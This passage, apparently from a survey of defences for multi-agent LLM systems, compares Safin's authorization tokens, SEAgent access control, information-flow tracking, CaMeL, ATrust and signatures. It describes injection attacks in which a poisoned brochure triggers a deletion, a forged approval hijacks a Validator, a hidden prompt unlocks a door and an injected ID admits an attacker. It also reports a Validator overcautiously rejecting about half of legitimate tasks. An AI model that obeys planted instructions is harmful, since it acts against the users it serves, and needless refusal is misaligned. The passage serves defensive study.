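Under memory poisoning, the check stopped every unsafe action, even though the review had failed every time. But the test set-up made both results very likely. The compromised routine never consulted the model, so the bypass rate had to be 100%. In the main tests, the oracle's policy also matched the labels that defined which tasks were unsafe.

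Safin and colleagues repeated the attacks with a hand-written list of permitted actions that did not use those labels, and again no unsafe action got through. But the same group wrote both the tasks and the list, and the two agreed in all 60 cases. The experiment is good evidence that the Executor enforced its policy, but little evidence of how often a real office would write the right one.

To see which component protected the pipeline, Safin and colleagues removed the token check and the policy oracle one at a time, in a single run of the 60 tasks. They gave the memory poisoning attacker the secret key for signing tokens. With only the token check, the pipeline did no better than with no authorization, because the attacker could sign its own approvals. With only the policy oracle, it was as safe as with both. Tokens may still help against an attacker without the key, but the experiment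 did not test that case.

The hijacking results mainly show lost function. No unsafe task got through even with the check off, so the check had nothing to stop. The forged approval was so blatant that the Validator became overcautious about every task and rejected about half of the legitimate ones. Authorization cannot recover those tasks because it can only block tasks the Validator has already approved. Safin and colleagues attribute the difference between 59.3% and 49.1% to variation in the Validator's judgement.

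They then added the Observer, an extra call to the same model between the Researcher and the Validator. The Observer removed claims that another agent had approved the task or that further oversight was unnecessary, without judging the task itself. The pipeline then blocked 8 of the 108 safe tasks, down from 53. The Validator also approved three of the 72 unsafe tasks, having approved none before, but the authorization check stopped all three. Safin and colleagues think the Validator had previously rejected tasks out of general suspicion and now had to judge them on their merits, which it sometimes did badly.

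The Observer would probably do worse against a subtler attacker. In a separate test, it flagged all 60 documents with a forged approval and none of the 60 clean ones, which suggests the forgeries were very easy to spot. The policy oracle doesn't have this weakness because it never reads the documents.

The hand-written policy has a different limitation. It checks the action and the resource but not whose task it is, so it sets one limit for the whole pipeline. If an office's policy allowed agents to delete agendas at all, it would also allow the deletion requested in the brochure.

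### Mandatory access control

Promptfoo's entry on confused deputies comes from *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, a paper by Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026). Promptfoo says it has no record of anyone independently reproducing the findings. The paper proposes SEAgent, a form of mandatory access control, in which a central authority sets rules that the programs subject to them cannot waive. An agent therefore cannot make an exception for another agent, even if it has been persuaded to.

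Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation more broadly than the four conditions used so far. If $T_q$ is the smallest set of actions needed to fulfil a user's request $q$, any agent action outside $T_q$ counts. Nobody knows $T_q$ in advance, so SEAgent approximates it with labels and rules:

1. The operator labels each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive it is, and whether its output is private or trustworthy. Agents and databases get a label of "trusted" or "unfiltered".
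2. While the agents work, SEAgent draws a graph with an arrow for each message, retrieval and tool call.
3. When an agent calls a tool, SEAgent searches the graph for forbidden routes. One rule denies the call if a route leads from an unfiltered agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity.
4. SEAgent blocks the call, allows it or asks the user, depending on the rule. If no rule matches, it allows the call.

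The test for confused deputies used a simulated smart home. A user installed a search agent from an outside source, and the agent's hidden system prompt made it ask the lock agent to unlock the front door. Without SEAgent, the lock agent complied. With SEAgent, the rule blocked the call because the search agent was labeled unfiltered and the lock had high sensitivity. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for this kind of attack, so the evidence is a single example with no success rate.

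That rule would not protect the agenda in the office, because the calling agent belongs to the office and would have the trusted label. A different rule might, since it denies sensitive tool calls on any route that starts at an unfiltered database, and a folder of suppliers' brochures surely counts as one. However, this rule has a single wildcard between the database and the tool, while the instruction in the brochure passes through two agents. Ji and colleagues intend wildcards to cover indirect routes, but the algorithm they print compares a rule only with routes of the same length, so taken literally it would miss this route.

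SEAgent cut the success rate of ordinary injection attacks on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, from 39.1% without a defence to zero. It also stopped every attack in a set of poisoned documents, where attacks on an undefended agent succeeded about 50% to 80% of the time, depending on the type of harm. The rules block whole routes whatever the text contains, so clever wording doesn't help the attacker. These results depend on correct labels, which Ji and colleagues produced with a language model and then checked by hand.

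How much these checks disrupt legitimate work depends on how often that work takes a forbidden route. On API-Bank, a benchmark of everyday tool tasks without attackers, SEAgent wrongly flagged two tasks that used three or more tools and none that used fewer. In both cases, an agent tried to record health data or book an appointment after looking something up on Wikipedia. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would end the false alarms, but it would also reopen a route for attackers, because anyone can edit Wikipedia.

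SEAgent also clears each agent's context after every round and brings back only what seems relevant. In a version of API-Bank that tested this memory, SEAgent's average accuracy was 68.3%, compared with 73.0% for an undefended agent. On tasks with two tools, SEAgent's accuracy was 50.0%, compared with 74.4% for the undefended agent.

It is not known how much legitimate delegation SEAgent's rules would block in teams of agents. Ji and colleagues measured SEAgent's effect on speed and task completion in travel and mortgage tasks with up to nine agents, but the benchmark's tools were simulated, so they skipped the labelling and did not enforce the rules. In the office, the database rule would stop every deletion that follows a search of the supplier folder, including those that employees want.

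Employees might then choose to always allow a pattern, which creates a permanent exception that overrides the general rule. That exception could let through an attack from the next poisoned brochure in the same folder.

### Following outside text through the system

SEAgent's graph is a form of information-flow tracking, which marks data from outside and limits what it may trigger. The strictest version assumes that a model's output depends on everything the model has read. Give outside text an integrity of 0 and trusted text an integrity of 1. Anything an agent writes then gets the lowest value among its inputs:

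$$I(\text{output}) = \min_k I(\text{input}_k).$$

A single brochure gives the calling agent's request an integrity of 0, however the agent words it, so the mark remains even when the paraphrase removes all other traces of the supplier. If the terminal accepts deletions only from requests with an integrity of 1, the attack fails.

Such a system must mark every outside source and carry the mark across every handoff. Like SEAgent's database rule, it also blocks deletions that employees want, because it cannot tell whether outside text influenced an agent or the agent merely read it. The attention-based detector that Gao and colleagues built could in principle limit the mark to text that prompted the tool call, but the system would then inherit the detector's errors.

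The CaMeL design avoids some of this by using two models. One plans the tool calls from the user's words alone, and the other reads outside text but cannot change the plan. This works when the user's request contains everything needed to plan the job, but often the next step depends on a website's instructions or on a code that arrives by email.

*ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose outside sources often contain instructions that the agent legitimately needs. The ATrust system starts by trusting only the user's query. After each tool call, a small fine-tuned model splits the result into pieces and tags each one as related or unrelated to the task. ATrust adds the related pieces to its trusted material and leaves out the rest, even if they are harmless. Each decision depends on the pieces accepted earlier.

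With GPT-4o as the agent's model, ATrust reduced the attack success rate on AgentDyn from 37.8% to 4.4% and raised task completion by 10%. With GPT-4o-mini, it reduced the attack success rate from 50.2% to 3.6% and lowered task completion by 1.7% when there was no attack. Agents remain much more useful with ATrust than with a fixed boundary. But ATrust lacks the certainty of a fixed rule because a learned model decides what to trust and some attacks still succeed.

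Zhang and Lu did not test requests between agents. Their threat model has one agent, an honest user and an attacker who plants text in outside data. ATrust might still protect the calling agent, since an order to delete an agenda is unrelated to delivery terms and the small model would probably discard it. But it could make the invoked agent less safe, because the peer request would replace the user's query, which ATrust trusts from the start, and the deletion would become the task. To prevent this, an office would also have to give the invoked agent the employee's original question, which again means passing information about the requester along with the task.

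### Signatures and verified identities

Many proposals for securing agents start with proof of identity. Safin and colleagues' tokens use a message authentication code. The sender computes a short code from the message and a secret key, and the receiver, which has the same key, repeats the calculation and compares the results. Without the key, an outsider cannot produce a valid code or alter the message unnoticed. A number that the receiver accepts only once prevents anyone from reusing an old approval. Verified agent identities apply the same idea to the sender, so the invoked agent can verify which agent is calling.

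These measures stop impersonation, so a stranger on the office network could not pose as the calling agent and order a deletion. But the brochure attack involves no impersonation. The calling agent wrote the request, the signature is valid, and the invoked agent correctly identifies the caller. The comment that started Google's privileged agents also came from the real adk-bot.

Safin and colleagues write that "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". Like a sender's name, a signature traces a request back only as far as the calling agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that even a well-identified agent can misuse valid authority when that authority is too broad or context is lost between steps.

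Signatures are more useful for protecting the permission record. In a single office, one application can keep the record out of the agents' reach. When agents belong to different companies, the record has to cross systems that no single party controls. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes authority passing along a chain of agents, any of which an attacker could target. If the employee's own system signs the record, an agent further down the chain cannot add a right to delete files undetected. The receiving company still has to trust that system and check that the record permits the action.

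Signing barely reduces what the system can do, although requests fail if a key has expired or gone missing. It depends on the keys staying secret. A shared key is a particular risk because anyone who can use it to check codes can also use it to create valid ones.

### The proposed security proxy

Lupinacci and colleagues propose a security proxy, a program that intercepts every tool call and analyses the command before passing it on. It could examine the command's structure, test the command in an isolated environment or, for critical operations, use formal verification to prove mathematically that the command has a required property. It would analyse commands that need administrator rights most thoroughly and give ordinary ones a lighter check. They left the design and evaluation to future work, so there are no figures for how many attacks the proxy would miss or how many legitimate commands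 it would block.

The proxy suits the attack they studied, in which an agent unpacks and runs a malicious program. In an isolated trial, such a program may well connect to the attacker's computer, which would expose it regardless of who asked the agent to run it. The proxy would also need to inspect a tool's arguments, since a tool that seems narrow can sometimes run arbitrary commands.

A proxy that analyses only the command has no reason to refuse a request to delete an old agenda. The command is short and well formed, contains no malicious code and does exactly what it appears to do. The problem is who ordered it. If the proxy also had a permission record, it would be a natural place to check the command against that record. Without one, it is closer to a malware scanner. Trial runs would also slow the agents down, and some malware behaves harmlessly when it detects a test environment.

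### Harm within the requester's permissions

A check on authority cannot stop a harmful action that the rules allow. If an employee may delete agendas and has asked an agent to tidy the folder, even a narrow permission record will allow some deletions, and the brochure can then influence which file the agent deletes.

Ji and colleagues demonstrated a version of this against CaMeL. A homeowner asks an agent to give his daughter access to the front door and says her ID is in a recent message. CaMeL correctly plans to read the message and then grant access. But an attacker has added text to the message that gives a different ID, and the agent lets the attacker in. The owner had requested both steps and was entitled to order them. A relevance filter like ATrust's could also struggle, because the task requires an ID. Source labels don't separate the real ID from the false one, since both are in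 the same message.

An attacker can steal data by combining permitted actions. An employee in human resources may be allowed to read medical records and send email, and an attacker could mislead the employee's agent into reading a record and then emailing it out. SEAgent has a rule that blocks emails after an agent has read highly sensitive personal data. This would stop the theft, but it would also stop the employee from emailing someone a copy of their own record. The rule covers only the email tool, so an attacker could try another way of sending data out.

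More precise permissions help when the user knows the details beforehand. For example, an employee can approve the deletion of three named files, and instructions in a brochure can't extend that approval to a fourth. The homeowner couldn't specify the ID in advance because the agent's task included looking it up.

In such cases a person can confirm the action just before it happens. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that a confirmation describe the actual effect, such as the recipients and attachment of an email, because users learn very little from a bare "continue?" The homeowner would need to see whose ID the agent was about to accept and know the daughter's ID or name well enough to notice the error. The office would do better to reserve confirmations for actions it cannot undo, since people who approve dozens of requests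 a day may stop reading them. If the agent moved old agendas to a holding folder, only emptying that folder would need a person's approval.
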